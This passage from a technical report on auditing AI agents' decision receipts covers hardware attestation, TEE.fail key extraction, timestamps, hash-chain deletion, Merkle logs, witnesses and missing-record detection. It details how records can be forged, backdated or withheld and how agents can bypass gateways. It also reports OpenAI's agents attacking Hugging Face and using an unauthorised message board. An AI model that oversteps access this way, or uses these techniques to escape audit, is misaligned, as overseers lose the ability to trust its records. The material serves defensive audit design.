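3. The auditor sends a nonce n, a random 32-byte number that she has never used before.
4. The gateway asks the chip for a report and passes it 64 bytes to include, SHA-256(pk) ‖ n, where pk is its public key.
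5. The chip puts these bytes into a report with the measurement and the firmware version, and signs it.
6. The gateway sends the auditor the report, pk and the chip's certificates.

Her program follows the certification path from the chip's key to AMD's root, which she has stored as an anchor for hardware reports only, and verifies the report's signature. It then checks that the nonce is hers, that the hash matches pk, and that she accepts the measurement and the firmware version. If every check passes, she can trace the receipt for the refused invoice back to AMD, because pk verifies the receipt, the report authenticates pk, and AMD certifies the chip that signed the report. Farley's ban on embedded keys exempts a key that an authenticated source independently confirms, and a hardware report can be that source.

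Without the hash of pk, the report would show only that a protected gateway existed somewhere, and the manufacturer could present the report with a key stored in an ordinary file. A matching nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the auditor chose the nonce, so the manufacturer can't send an old report from a gateway version it has since replaced.

She doesn't need a new report for every receipt. As long as the measured software never releases the private key, every signature under pk came from that software, so she can save pk and use it to check receipts in the spring. If she first asks for a report in April 2027, it will describe the gateway as it is then, and will cover the September receipt only if the gateway still has the same key. A restart destroys a key held only in memory. The manufacturer should therefore collect reports as it goes along, using nonces from someone outside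 the company, and keep them with the receipts.

cMCP, an open-source gateway for agents' tool calls, is a working example. According to PyPI's *cMCP* (2026), its signing key never leaves the TEE, its records include the public key, and it treats an attestation as fresh for 24 hours by default. It also adds the hash of the policy files to the hardware report at startup, supposedly before any code runs. That can't be literally true, because the gateway is code and it computes the hash. The auditor must therefore check the gateway's own measurement before she relies on the policy hash.

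### What the auditor must supply

A measurement is a hash, and the verifier needs an expected value to compare it with. If she gets that value from the manufacturer, a match shows that the company runs the image it told her about. That image might contain a line of code that records every approval above $200,000 as a denial. It might also let administrators log in to the VM and copy the key, and the attestation report would still be valid.

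A reproducible build solves part of this problem. The gateway's developer publishes the source code and exact build instructions, and anyone who follows them gets the same bytes and can calculate the expected measurement. Someone the auditor trusts still has to read the code. If the build isn't reproducible, she can accept a build service's signed statement of which source it compiled, but she then has to trust that service. Siddique, chief platform officer of the confidential-computing company OPAQUE, lists such build records for cMCP itself as future work in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (2026).

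She also needs a minimum firmware version, because a chip with faulty firmware can sign a correct-looking report for a machine it fails to protect. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, Google disclosed a weakness in February 2025 in how AMD processors checked microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. The weakness let malicious microcode load under SEV-SNP.

Finally, the auditor has to know which machine she is dealing with. The employee from accounts could rent a SEV-SNP machine by the hour, install the same gateway with a copy of the manufacturer's policy, and send it requests himself. The chip would be genuine and both hashes would match. His gateway would refuse $240,000, as the manufacturer's did, but it would approve five payments of $48,000 and sign valid receipts for them. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about a company network, which shouldn't admit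 every healthy laptop of a certain make. The auditor can guard against this by also getting pk from the manufacturer and comparing it with the key in the report, or by accepting only particular chips.

### What the report does not cover

The gateway decides on whatever request it receives. The manufacturer could write a small program that poses as the agent and requests $240,000, then show the auditor the denial while the real agent pays through another channel. Every check would pass, because the gateway did refuse that request.

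The report also doesn't cover the tool server that handles the agent's calls. Siddique says that a cMCP record covers which tools the agent called through the gateway, the policy decision on each call, and which policy was loaded. Extending attestation to the tool server is left for a second phase. Siddique also points out that attestation doesn't show that the policy is the right one.

Attestation doesn't prevent backdating either. Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no internal clock and can't rely on an external one, which the manufacturer can set back.

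A launch measurement also stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug in the running gateway. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* calls launch-time attestation foundational but describes continuous attestation at runtime as "largely undefined". The draft that MITRE (2026) released for public review in July supplements evidence about the platform and software image with a runtime layer that covers the kernel and running processes.

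The gateway's settings can matter as much as its code. In cMCP's `advisory` mode, which the quick-start example uses, the gateway logs a denial but forwards the call anyway. The $240,000 could have left the company despite a genuine, hardware-backed `deny`. The default is `enforcing`, but cMCP's PyPI description lists "runtime config injection" among the risks the first phase leaves open, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the measurement shows which mode was in force.

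### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a format for hardware-attested records of what an AI agent ran under and which tools it used. cMCP is its reference implementation. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that OPAQUE had contributed the specification and that the foundation would govern it.

According to the announcement, AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) developed TRACE together. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) describes TRACE as OPAQUE's work, with support from the other four. The announcement also named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mention of the coalition from their statements.

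The sample in PyPI's *TRACE* (2026), the project's page on the Python package index, describes an agent that processes payments. Its main fields are:

| Field | Content in the sample | What the auditor needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The agent's identifier | A source that links the identifier to the manufacturer |
| `model` | Provider, model, version and a hash of the weights | The weights, or someone who has hashed them |
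| `runtime` | `amd-sev-snp` and a measurement | The chip's signed report and an expected measurement |
| `policy` | Hash, version and enforcement mode | The policy files |
| `data_class` | `confidential` | Whoever chose the label |
| `tool_transcript` | A hash, and a count of three calls | The transcript |
| `build_provenance` | The builder and a hash of the software | Trust in the build service |
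| `appraisal` | `affirming`, and the address of an attestation service | The service's key |
| `transparency` | A link to a public registry | The registry |
| `cnf` | A public key | The chip's signed report |

The project's claim that each field is "independently verifiable" is too strong. An outside verifier cannot check whether data deserved the label `confidential`. The sample names a commercial model from Anthropic and gives a hash of its weights, but a gateway that reaches a model over its provider's API never has the weights, so it must copy the hash from someone else.

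The sample also contains no signed hardware report, only the measurement as a line of text. Without that report, an auditor would have to trust an embedded key, because a forger can write any measurement next to his own key. Siddique says that cMCP's verification software has passed end-to-end tests on a real SEV-SNP report from Microsoft Azure and a real TDX report from Google Cloud, so the hardware check itself works.

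For the refused invoice, she'd also need the underlying log, because the sample gives the number of tool calls but no decisions. By default, cMCP produces one signed record per session. That record contains the start, end and length of a hash chain of individual decisions, and the `deny` is an entry in that chain. Operators can choose a record per call instead.

The backers give several reasons for the format. In the Linux Foundation's announcement, Siddique argues that such evidence can become a standard only if it is portable, independently verifiable and outside the control of the vendor producing it. Intel's Anand Pashupathy wants companies to have evidence of an agent's identity, authority and policies before the agent accesses data or delegates work. TII's Najwa Aaraj adds that records need signatures that quantum computers can't break, since people may have to check the records many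 years later.

AMD and Intel also sell the processors that TRACE relies on. In his own article, Siddique proposes keeping the format open but having a commercial authority, like a certificate authority, vouch for records at scale. He concedes that this would restore some of the concentration an open format should avoid, and that formats tend to drift towards the needs of their largest implementer.

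TRACE is at version 0.1, and its developers warn of breaking changes before 1.0. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but this is weak evidence of use because automated builds download the same package repeatedly. A talk page from *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), where TRACE was launched, still lists hardware-backed proof of which agent code is running as an unsolved problem.

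OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did", according to Infosecurity Magazine. The claim to prove what agents did goes beyond Siddique's account, in which a record covers nothing beyond the gateway. OPAQUE also cited the recent incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. A TRACE record might have shown which controls were loaded at the time, but it wouldn't have included any actions that bypassed the gateway.

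### Should a receipt need special hardware?

*The Vaara Receipt* (Sirkkavaara, 2026) does not require hardware attestation as a trust root. Revision 07 of the draft, from August 2026, calls the format "root-agnostic", meaning that a verifier can check the same receipt whether its key was in a SEV-SNP machine, on a server with a TPM or in ordinary software. The evidence comes from the signature and an optional outside timestamp. An operator can also convert the receipt into an RFC 9334 attestation result.

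Anyone with the receipt, the underlying record and the key can check the receipt using standard libraries, even if the issuer and the chip maker no longer offer any service. A small company can start on the server it already has by adding one line of code above a function, then move to protected hardware later without changing the receipt format. If a chip maker's root fails, the signature still shows which key signed the receipt.

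cMCP's developers argue that software alone can't support the claims people want to make. An administrator could swap the policy after someone approved it, since the program that checks the policy's hash runs on a system the administrator controls. Malicious code in the same process could flip `deny` to `allow` in memory. And whoever holds a software key can rebuild a valid log after the event.

Sirkkavaara is right about the format, but cMCP's developers are also right that a software key proves little to an outsider. Sirkkavaara promises that an outside party can recompute what a system was permitted to do and what it did, "without trusting the operator". An outsider can redo the arithmetic without that trust, but a manufacturer that holds the key can still make every hash match a false record. The draft also permits HS256, which uses one shared secret for signing and checking, so an auditor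 who can check such a receipt could also have forged it and can't use it to convince anyone else.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) makes attestation optional and lets it range from an agent's own signed assertion to full hardware evidence, depending on how strong the auditor needs the evidence to be. This seems the most practical arrangement, provided the auditor's program shows which kind she has. The program should determine this from the hardware report, not from a field in the receipt. With its default `auto` setting, cMCP looks for SEV-SNP, then TDX, then a TPM, and falls back to software if it finds none.

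### The physical attacks of 2025

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on servers with DDR5 memory. They put a device called an interposer between the processor and a memory module and recorded the encrypted traffic. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who records the traffic while a program uses a secret key can match repeated ciphertexts and work out the key. WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks published shortly before, exploited the same weakness on servers with older DDR4 memory.

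The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

Researchers extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation reports from one of Intel's fifth-generation Xeon servers. The machine had Intel's `UpToDate` status, so requiring a minimum firmware version would not have excluded it. With that key, they could sign reports for SGX or TDX software that ran with no protection at all. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for protected graphics processors by presenting a report from a different computer as their own. One application they broke this way was a front end for a language model, whose users would have believed their conversations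 were protected.

On AMD Zen 5 processors with SEV-SNP, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a protected VM. Siddique writes that TEE.fail took attestation keys from both SEV-SNP and TDX systems, but Chuang and colleagues report this only for Intel. On their website, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025), they also limit the claim about attestation keys to "some cases".

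For receipts, the AMD result is nearly as bad. A manufacturer that extracts the receipt key from its own gateway does not need to forge a report, because the genuine report already attests to that key. The demonstration used ECDSA signatures, whereas acta and cMCP use Ed25519. Ed25519 also performs its main calculation with a secret number, so it would be unwise to rely on the difference for protection.

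SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that both companies published advisories. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel also considers them out of scope and has indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in current processors. They expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

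### When the suspect owns the machine

The makers' answer is reasonable for the use they had in mind. A hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company worries about hackers and curious administrators, and relies on the company to guard the building. Chuang and colleagues object that many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. They demonstrated the problem on BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions and handles millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could read BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

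An auditor who distrusts the manufacturer faces the same problem as BuilderNet's users. If the gateway is in the manufacturer's server room, the manufacturer has all the physical access it needs. Attestation improves the auditor's odds as a second signer would, by a factor of 1/b, where b is the probability that a manufacturer willing to lie could sign a false record despite the hardware. With invented numbers, if b is 1 in 50 because the manufacturer can reach the machine only over a network, her odds rise from 18:1 to 900:1. If the manufacturer has physical access to the machine and b is 1 in 2, they rise only to 36:1. If it can get the same false record by sending the gateway an invented request, b is 1 and the hardware doesn't improve her odds.

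Attestation is still useful against most people inside the company. Employees in accounts can't get into the server room, and the gateway's administrators may work in another city. A measured gateway with no administrator login gives the internal auditor better protection than a promise that another department looks after the key.

An outside auditor could ask the manufacturer to run the gateway at a cloud company. The manufacturer would then control the software but not the building, and would need the cloud company's help to attach a device to the server's memory. The auditor would still have to confirm that the chip is in the cloud company's building. Otherwise, the manufacturer could buy one second-hand Intel server, extract its key, and sign reports that falsely describe a fully protected gateway. A program that accepts reports from any up-to-date Intel chip would accept them until Intel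 revoked that key.

Chuang and colleagues describe two defences, which several blockchain projects are now building. One checks that the hardware is in a secure cloud data centre. The other accepts only individual processors on a list of those known to be in secure places. Birkholz and colleagues had already described the second in 2023, noting that an organisation may trust devices on its own premises but not identical ones that belong to others. The auditor would leave processors on the manufacturer's premises off the list, and the cloud company would have to tell her which processors are in its building.

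## Timestamps, public logs and missing receipts

Even if the auditor has the gateway's real key and every signature in her file verifies, the manufacturer can still mislead her. Because it holds the private key, it could have signed the denial in February and dated it 14 September. It could also have left an awkward receipt out of the file, or given its bank a different set of receipts. She can detect any of this only if someone outside the manufacturer kept evidence at the time.

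### What a timestamp authority signs

The usual protocol for outside timestamps is RFC 3161, by Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. To get a timestamp for the denial:

1. The gateway signs the receipt and hashes it, signature included.
2. It sends the hash to a timestamp authority, with the name of the hash function and a nonce.
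3. The authority checks that the hash has the right length, adds the time from its own clock and signs the result, which is called a token.
4. The gateway checks that the token contains its hash and nonce, and stores it with the receipt.

The authority signs these main fields:

| Field | Content for the denial |
|---|---|
| `messageImprint` | The hash function and the hash |
| `genTime` | `20260914091246Z`, or 09:12:46 UTC on 14 September 2026 |
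| `accuracy` | One second |
| `serialNumber` | A number that this authority uses only once |
| `policy` | An identifier for the authority's rules |
| `nonce` | The gateway's random number |

The token is accurate to one second, so it shows that the hash, and therefore the receipt, existed by 09:12:47. If the manufacturer writes a new denial in February, an honest authority will give it a token dated February.

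The token does not show that the denial is true. Adams and colleagues forbid the authority to examine the hash beyond its length, and the authority never receives the receipt, so it would issue a token for a false denial too. The manufacturer could sign both a denial and an approval on 14 September, get tokens for both, and in the spring produce whichever one suits it. Tokens do not name the requester, and the authority need not publish them, so the auditor has no list to check for the second one.

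If the gateway hashes only the payload, the token shows that the text existed in September, but the manufacturer could have signed it later. The protocol's appendix on timestamping signatures therefore uses a hash of the signature.

A token also shows only the latest time at which the gateway could have signed the receipt. To show the earliest time, the receipt must contain something that nobody could have known before then. For example, the gateway could put the hash of its newest token into the next receipt, to show that it signed that receipt after the authority issued the token.

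In a hash chain, a token for one receipt also covers all the receipts before it. A gateway that issues 2,400 receipts a day could therefore request one token an hour instead of one per receipt. The manufacturer would then have up to an hour to rewrite a receipt before anyone outside had evidence of the original. Adams and colleagues suggest timestamping a signature within minutes or hours.

The auditor has to trust the authority's clock and its key. Anyone who steals the key can sign tokens with any date, so after a theft no token signed with that key is reliable on its own. Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities, or consulting the authority's record of the tokens it issued. They also allow an organisation to run an authority for internal use, but one run by the manufacturer would not help an outside auditor.

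### Removing the last three receipts

Suppose the gateway issued a hash chain of 100 receipts in one day, R₁ to R₁₀₀, and hᵢ is the SHA-256 hash of Rᵢ. Because of a bug, the last three approve payments of $80,000 each to the supplier whose $240,000 invoice the gateway had refused. The manufacturer deletes these three and gives the auditor the rest:

| Check | Full chain | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
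| Valid signatures | 100 of 100 | 97 of 97 |
| Links that match | 99 of 99 | 96 of 96 |
| First receipt has no previous hash | Yes | Yes |

If an operator deletes every receipt after R₉₇, every check still passes, because the gateway signed R₉₇ before the later receipts existed and R₉₇ therefore cannot refer to them. Deleting R₅₀ would be detectable, because R₅₁ contains its hash. Farley considers removal from the end the omission most worth guarding against, because the receipt an operator would rather hide is usually recent.

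The remedy in section 9.7 of the acta draft is a commitment, a signed statement of the number of receipts and the hash of the last one. In this example, it would contain 100 and h₁₀₀. If the auditor received it that evening, she can tell in the spring that three receipts are missing, but not what they contained.

The manufacturer might instead rebuild the chain. It replaces the three approvals with three denials, recomputes the hashes and signs the new receipts, which takes a fraction of a second. It could just as easily rebuild all 100 from scratch. The count is 100 again, so a count alone would not expose the change, but the final hash is no longer h₁₀₀. (The final hash alone would expose the deletion too. The count adds the number of missing receipts.)

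A commitment protects only the receipts that existed when it was made. If the auditor's latest commitment contains 60 and h₆₀, she can hash the 60th receipt in her file and compare the result with h₆₀ to confirm that the first 60 are unchanged. The manufacturer could have rewritten or removed any later receipt. She should therefore agree on a schedule for commitments with the manufacturer in advance, so that she knows to ask questions when one is missing.

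Farley warns that a commitment stored next to the receipts gives no protection against someone who deletes the receipts, because that person can delete the commitment too. The commitment has to be stored somewhere the issuer can't later rewrite, and the draft lets each installation choose where. Without a commitment, a verifier must not report a set of receipts as complete and should report only that the receipts are intact.

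A commitment covers only receipts in the chain, and chaining is optional in the acta format. The format doesn't distinguish a standalone receipt from the first in a chain, since neither has a `previousReceiptHash`. The gateway could have issued the three approvals as standalone receipts, and a commitment to 97 receipts would then have been accurate. Before the audit period starts, the auditor should ask for a single chain that includes every decision, though she still needs other evidence that the manufacturer complied.

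### halo-record and its witness

Kuan's *halo-record* implements this remedy. It is a Python package that records an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. A witness, meaning a party outside the operator's control, periodically receives only the number of records and the hash of the latest one, so the operator does not have to disclose the records themselves. The package also has a command that compares a chain of records with what the witness stored.

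The package's documentation distinguishes integrity from completeness. According to Kuan, a chain that the operator holds proves that nobody edited or reordered the records, but the operator can delete an embarrassing day's records and recompute the hashes, or never record an event at all.

The first half of this is overstated. The records form a plain, unsigned hash chain, which is advertised in the documentation as checkable without a secret, but it can also be rebuilt without one. An operator who can recompute the hashes after deleting a record can also recompute them after editing one, as can the employee from accounts if he can write to the file. Without an outside copy of a hash, the chain detects only damage and careless editing. The project's slogan, an audit trail "the vendor runs but cannot edit", is accurate only for records that a trustworthy witness has already covered.

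Anyone can run a witness, including the operator, but Help Net Security's *Halo-record* explains that an operator-run witness proves nothing to a customer. Kuan hopes to fund the project by running a hosted witness, and told Help Net Security that vendors will sign up because it helps them close deals. He also said that the project's current users are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

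### Inclusion and consistency proofs

To confirm that R₃ belongs to the hash chain that ends in h₁₀₀, the auditor must have the 97 receipts after it. Public logs usually avoid this by arranging their entries in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers two hashes below it.

Take a log with five entries, where the third is the denial. L₁ to L₅ are the hashes of the entries, and H(x, y) is the hash of x and y joined together. (Real logs add a different prefix to entries and to pairs, so that nobody can present one as the other.)

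```
              root5
             /     \
            C       L5
          /   \
         A     B
        / \   / \
      L1  L2 L3  L4
```

A = H(L₁, L₂)

B = H(L₃, L₄)

C = H(A, B)

root₅ = H(C, L₅)

The log's operator signs root₅ together with the number of entries. Changing any entry changes the root.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For the denial, the log supplies L₄, A and L₅. The auditor hashes her copy of the denial to get L₃ and works upwards:

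B = H(L₃, L₄), then C = H(A, B), then root₅ = H(C, L₅)

If the result equals the signed root, the denial is the log's third entry. She needed three hashes, or 96 bytes, and did not see any other entry. The number of hashes grows with the logarithm of the log's size, so checking an entry in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only added entries since an earlier time. Suppose the auditor saved the signed root when the log had three entries:

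root₃ = H(A, L₃)

The log now has five, and its operator sends her A, L₃, L₄ and L₅. She makes two calculations:

H(A, L₃), which must equal the root₃ she saved

H(H(A, H(L₃, L₄)), L₅), which must equal the new root₅

If both match, the first three entries and their order are unchanged. Replacing the denial with an approval would change L₃. To pass the first test, the operator would then need to find other values that hash to the old root₃, which nobody knows how to do.

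### Split views and witnesses

These proofs don't stop a dishonest log operator from keeping two trees. The operator could create a split view by showing the auditor a tree with the denial as its third entry and the bank a tree with an approval in that position. The operator can provide valid inclusion and consistency proofs for each tree as it grows.

If the auditor and the bank compare their signed roots, they will find two different roots for a log of five entries, which proves that the operator cheated. If their roots are for logs of different sizes, they can ask the operator for a consistency proof, which it won't be able to produce. Both checks work only if the auditor and the bank know about each other and compare their roots.

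Witness cosigning makes the comparison routine. Figuera traces it to CoSi, a protocol that Syta and colleagues published in 2016, in which a diverse group of witnesses must validate a statement before any client accepts it. For a log, it works roughly like this:

1. The log sends each witness its new root and size, with a consistency proof from the last root that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof and signs the new root and size.
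3. The log publishes these signatures with the root.
4. The auditor accepts the root only if enough witnesses have signed it, using witness keys that she obtained beforehand.

An honest witness that has signed a root from the auditor's tree will refuse to sign roots from the bank's tree, because no consistency proof connects the two trees, but a dishonest witness may sign roots from both.

Suppose there are n witnesses, f of them are dishonest, and a verifier requires k signatures. To show two views, the log needs 2k signatures. Honest witnesses provide one each and dishonest witnesses two, so the most it can get is (n − f) + 2f = n + f. A split view is therefore possible only if

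f ≥ 2k − n

For five witnesses:

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 |

Requiring signatures from only three of the five witnesses gives little protection, because one dishonest witness can sign two conflicting roots and complete the set of signatures for both. Requiring all five is safest, but then the log can't publish an acceptable root while any witness is offline.

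halo-record's witness does less than this. It receives a count and a hash but no consistency proof, so it can't tell whether the chain behind today's hash extends yesterday's. Someone with the full chain has to compare it with every pair of numbers that the witness stored. An operator could also keep two chains and register them with two witnesses. The customer would then need to know about both.

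### RFC 9943 and the log's own receipts

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), published in June as RFC 9943, defines a general architecture for such logs. It is the finished core of SCITT, the framework that Emirdag and Toraman adapt in their drafts on agents, and unlike the receipt formats, it is an approved IETF standards-track document. It generalises Certificate Transparency, under which certificate authorities submit website certificates to public logs. With such a log, Google could have found DigiNotar's false certificate without waiting for a user to report a warning.

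The architecture was designed for software suppliers, but its roles fit the invoice:

| Term in RFC 9943 | In the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The gateway, which signs the denial |
| Signed statement | The denial, in a suitable format |
| Transparency service | The organisation that runs the log |
| Registration policy | The rules for what the log accepts |
| Receipt | The service's signed proof that the denial is in the log |

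"Receipt" has two meanings here. A decision receipt comes from the gateway and records what it decided, while a receipt in RFC 9943 comes from the log and shows that the log contains an entry. "Log receipt" is a clearer name for the second kind. A log receipt alone does not show what the gateway decided about the $240,000.

To register the denial, the manufacturer logs in to the transparency service. The service verifies the gateway's signature, checks for the required fields and applies its registration policy. It then adds the statement to the log and returns a log receipt, which anyone can check later without contacting the service. Statements must use COSE_Sign1, the compact binary format that Sello also uses, so an acta receipt in JSON needs a wrapper. If the content is confidential, the gateway can register a statement that contains only a hash of that content.

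The service must also record its policy and its list of accepted trust anchors in the log. The auditor can then look up which issuers' keys the service accepted in September and repeat its checks.

#### Which keys the auditor needs

Under RFC 9943, a verifier must trust the key and identity of at least one service that issued a log receipt for the statement. Birkholz and colleagues allow the verifier to skip checking the issuer's signature, on the assumption that the service has checked it. This would be unwise for the denial, because a registration policy may admit every authenticated customer, and the employee from accounts could then open an account in his own name and register a forgery. The auditor should check the denial against the gateway's key and the log receipt against the service's key. If she relies on witnesses, she needs their keys too.

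The manufacturer should not run the transparency service. If it holds both keys, the log receipt only adds a second signature from the same owner.

#### What registration leaves open

Birkholz and colleagues say that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it. An issuer can register a false statement, or register some statements and withhold others. Entries may appear in a different order from the one in which the issuer signed them, and the service supplies the registration time.

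They advise verifiers to accept only statements that have a log receipt from a service the verifier trusts. The manufacturer would then have to register in September any denial it might want to use in the spring. It could still leave the three $80,000 approvals unregistered, since it would prefer never to show them to anyone.

The architecture requires that everyone with access to the log sees the same sequence, but the chosen data structure determines how. Log receipts must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. An auditor who wants protection against split views therefore has to ask how a particular service provides it.

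### What Rekor adds

Rekor is the public log of the Sigstore project, whose short-lived certificates can replace permanent signing keys. Farley describes it as an optional way to show when an acta receipt existed, meant to stop operators from backdating receipts. The manufacturer submits the receipt in DSSE, a general-purpose envelope for signed data, and gets back an inclusion proof and a signed time of entry. Farley reports a working proof of concept. Rekor also has a simpler entry type that takes only a hash and a signature, but it requires a variant of Ed25519 that acta signatures don't use, one that hashes the message first.

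Unlike an RFC 3161 token, a Rekor entry is public. If the manufacturer registers both a denial and an approval, an auditor who searches the log may find both. The manufacturer can't later remove either without help from the log's operators, and anyone who kept an older root could detect the removal.

Farley says the entry proves that a receipt existed at a specific time without anyone having to trust the receipt's operator. That is right, but the auditor has to trust Rekor's clock and signing key instead. She also can't assume that the manufacturer registered every receipt.

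### Whether the log returned everything

Figuera distinguishes proof that a record is in the log from proof that a search returned all the matching records. In Figuera's example, a log holds 20 receipts about the manufacturer's agent, but its operator returns only ten, each with a valid signature and a valid inclusion proof.

The log's operator may withhold entries on purpose. In Sello, services sign receipts and encrypt them for the agent's owner, so the operator can't read them. But the operator can see which service signed each receipt and which authorization token the agent used, so it could hide all of one agent's receipts.

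Receipts can also go missing without bad intent. The tree may contain an entry that the search index lacks. Figuera notes that Rekor doesn't index arbitrary fields from COSE headers, so a search for Sello's token hash may not work without extra software. The owner may also search the wrong log. Sello's program for searching Rekor carries a warning that it doesn't prove it found every receipt.

Figuera proposes three remedies, none of which version 0.1 of Sello provides:

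| Remedy | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signed search results | The log signs a statement that these are all the matching entries up to a stated tree size | The statement may be false, and someone must search the whole log to prove it |
| Full download | The owner copies the log and searches it locally | Each owner has to store and process everyone's entries |
| Several logs | The service submits each receipt to independent logs, and the owner searches them all | All the logs may withhold the receipt, or the service may have used only one |

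Downloading the full log gives the strongest evidence. The owner can recompute the root from the entries and compare it with one that witnesses have signed. A match rules out any omission up to the log size that the signed root covers. The download may be manageable, since ten million Sello receipts at 467 bytes each take up about 4.7 GB.

To use several logs in Sello, a service would have to sign a separate copy of the receipt for each one, because each receipt names its log in the signed header and the owner rejects a receipt that comes from any other log. The owner should then be able to count the copies as one event, because Figuera's rule for recognising repeated receipts compares the service, the token, the action, the hashes and the time to the second, and ignores the log's address.

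### Events that nobody recorded

These measures protect only records that somebody created. If the agent pays a supplier through a connection that bypasses the gateway, there is no receipt for a log to include or a witness to cover. The log will be complete and still not show the payment, so the auditor can only look for signs that a receipt should exist.

#### Sequence numbers

In Emirdag's design, the gateway numbers its own receipts, so it can skip an event without leaving a gap. Numbers help more if another party assigns or sees them. For example, the agent could number its requests and the payment service could store the numbers. If the service received requests 41, 42 and 44, the gateway should have a receipt for denying request 43. But a hijacked agent could send an unnumbered request or reuse an old number, so the service would have to reject both.

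#### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a signed message that a system sends at fixed intervals even if nothing has happened. If the gateway sends the auditor its current receipt count and latest hash every minute, she can tell an hour when nothing happened from an hour whose records are missing. She can also detect the deletion of any receipts by the manufacturer, except those issued since the last heartbeat.

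Figuera sketches a version for Sello in which the authorization token names certain services that must issue heartbeats throughout a session, whether or not the agent calls them. Missing heartbeats would then be evidence of suppression, although an ordinary network failure could also cause them. The operator could block the traffic that carries the heartbeats, so Figuera also suggests sending them directly to the owner, but calls this only a partial fix. A gateway can also send every heartbeat while the agent makes payments by another route.

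#### Other parties' records

When money is involved, the most useful check is to compare the receipts with another company's records. Suppose the gateway's receipts show 412 approved payments in September, but the payment service lists 415. At least three payments have no approval receipt, so somebody either bypassed the gateway or removed receipts. The auditor should match individual payments, because the totals would still be equal if one receipt were missing and one approved payment never went out.

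Figuera suggests a similar comparison between Sello receipts and the agent's activity log. Figuera concludes that if the log contains a call without a matching receipt, either the agent is lying or the service is colluding with someone. A missing receipt can also have an innocent cause, such as the service crashing before it submitted the receipt.

This method works poorly for refusals. The payment service can confirm that it did not pay the $240,000, but not that the agent ever asked.

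### Records in the Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows how hard it is for outsiders to check that records are complete. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, and OpenAI held the records of what they did. It brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it also engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

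METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood, lists two main sources. One was a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unauthorised message board. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and unedited reasoning of one agent run. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

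OpenAI also set the period under investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. METR says the period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts that the investigators reviewed were from 7 July or later.

The first visit was supposed to be the only one, but the investigators returned in early August with questions about how OpenAI had put the datasets together. They noted in their second report that the data might be incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back on 15 and 16 August and gave them a broader set of transcripts. METR praises OpenAI's openness and says the additional data greatly improved the work.

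Even so, METR reports that the datasets were missing a small fraction of the communication and activity related to the attack. Agents had also used other, less important message boards. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

The investigators could therefore find some gaps, but they could not independently rule out others because OpenAI supplied the records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation. If it had sent an outside witness the number of runs and a root hash of their transcripts every hour, the investigators could have checked whether any transcripts were missing or altered. This would not have covered messages the agents exchanged through channels OpenAI wasn't recording.

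## Managing keys over the life of a receipt

The gateway signed the denial of 14 September 2026 with a key it had been using since 1 June. The auditor checks the signature in April 2027, and a court might want to check it again in 2033. By then the manufacturer will have changed keys several times, someone may have stolen one of the old ones, and Ed25519 itself may no longer be safe.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives general guidance on managing keys in *Recommendation for Key Management*. The 2020 edition (Barker, 2020) stays in force until NIST completes a draft revision (Barker and Barker, 2025), which adds algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. NIST took comments on the draft until February 2026.

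### From creation to retirement

Barker and Barker describe a key's life as a series of states. For the gateway's signing key, they amount to this:

| State | What the gateway may do with the private key |
|---|---|
| Pre-activation | Prove that it holds the key, for example to a certificate authority |
| Active | Sign receipts |
| Suspended | Nothing, while someone investigates a possible theft |
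| Compromised | Nothing, though others may still check old signatures if they know the risk |
| Destroyed | Nothing, because the key no longer exists |

#### Custody

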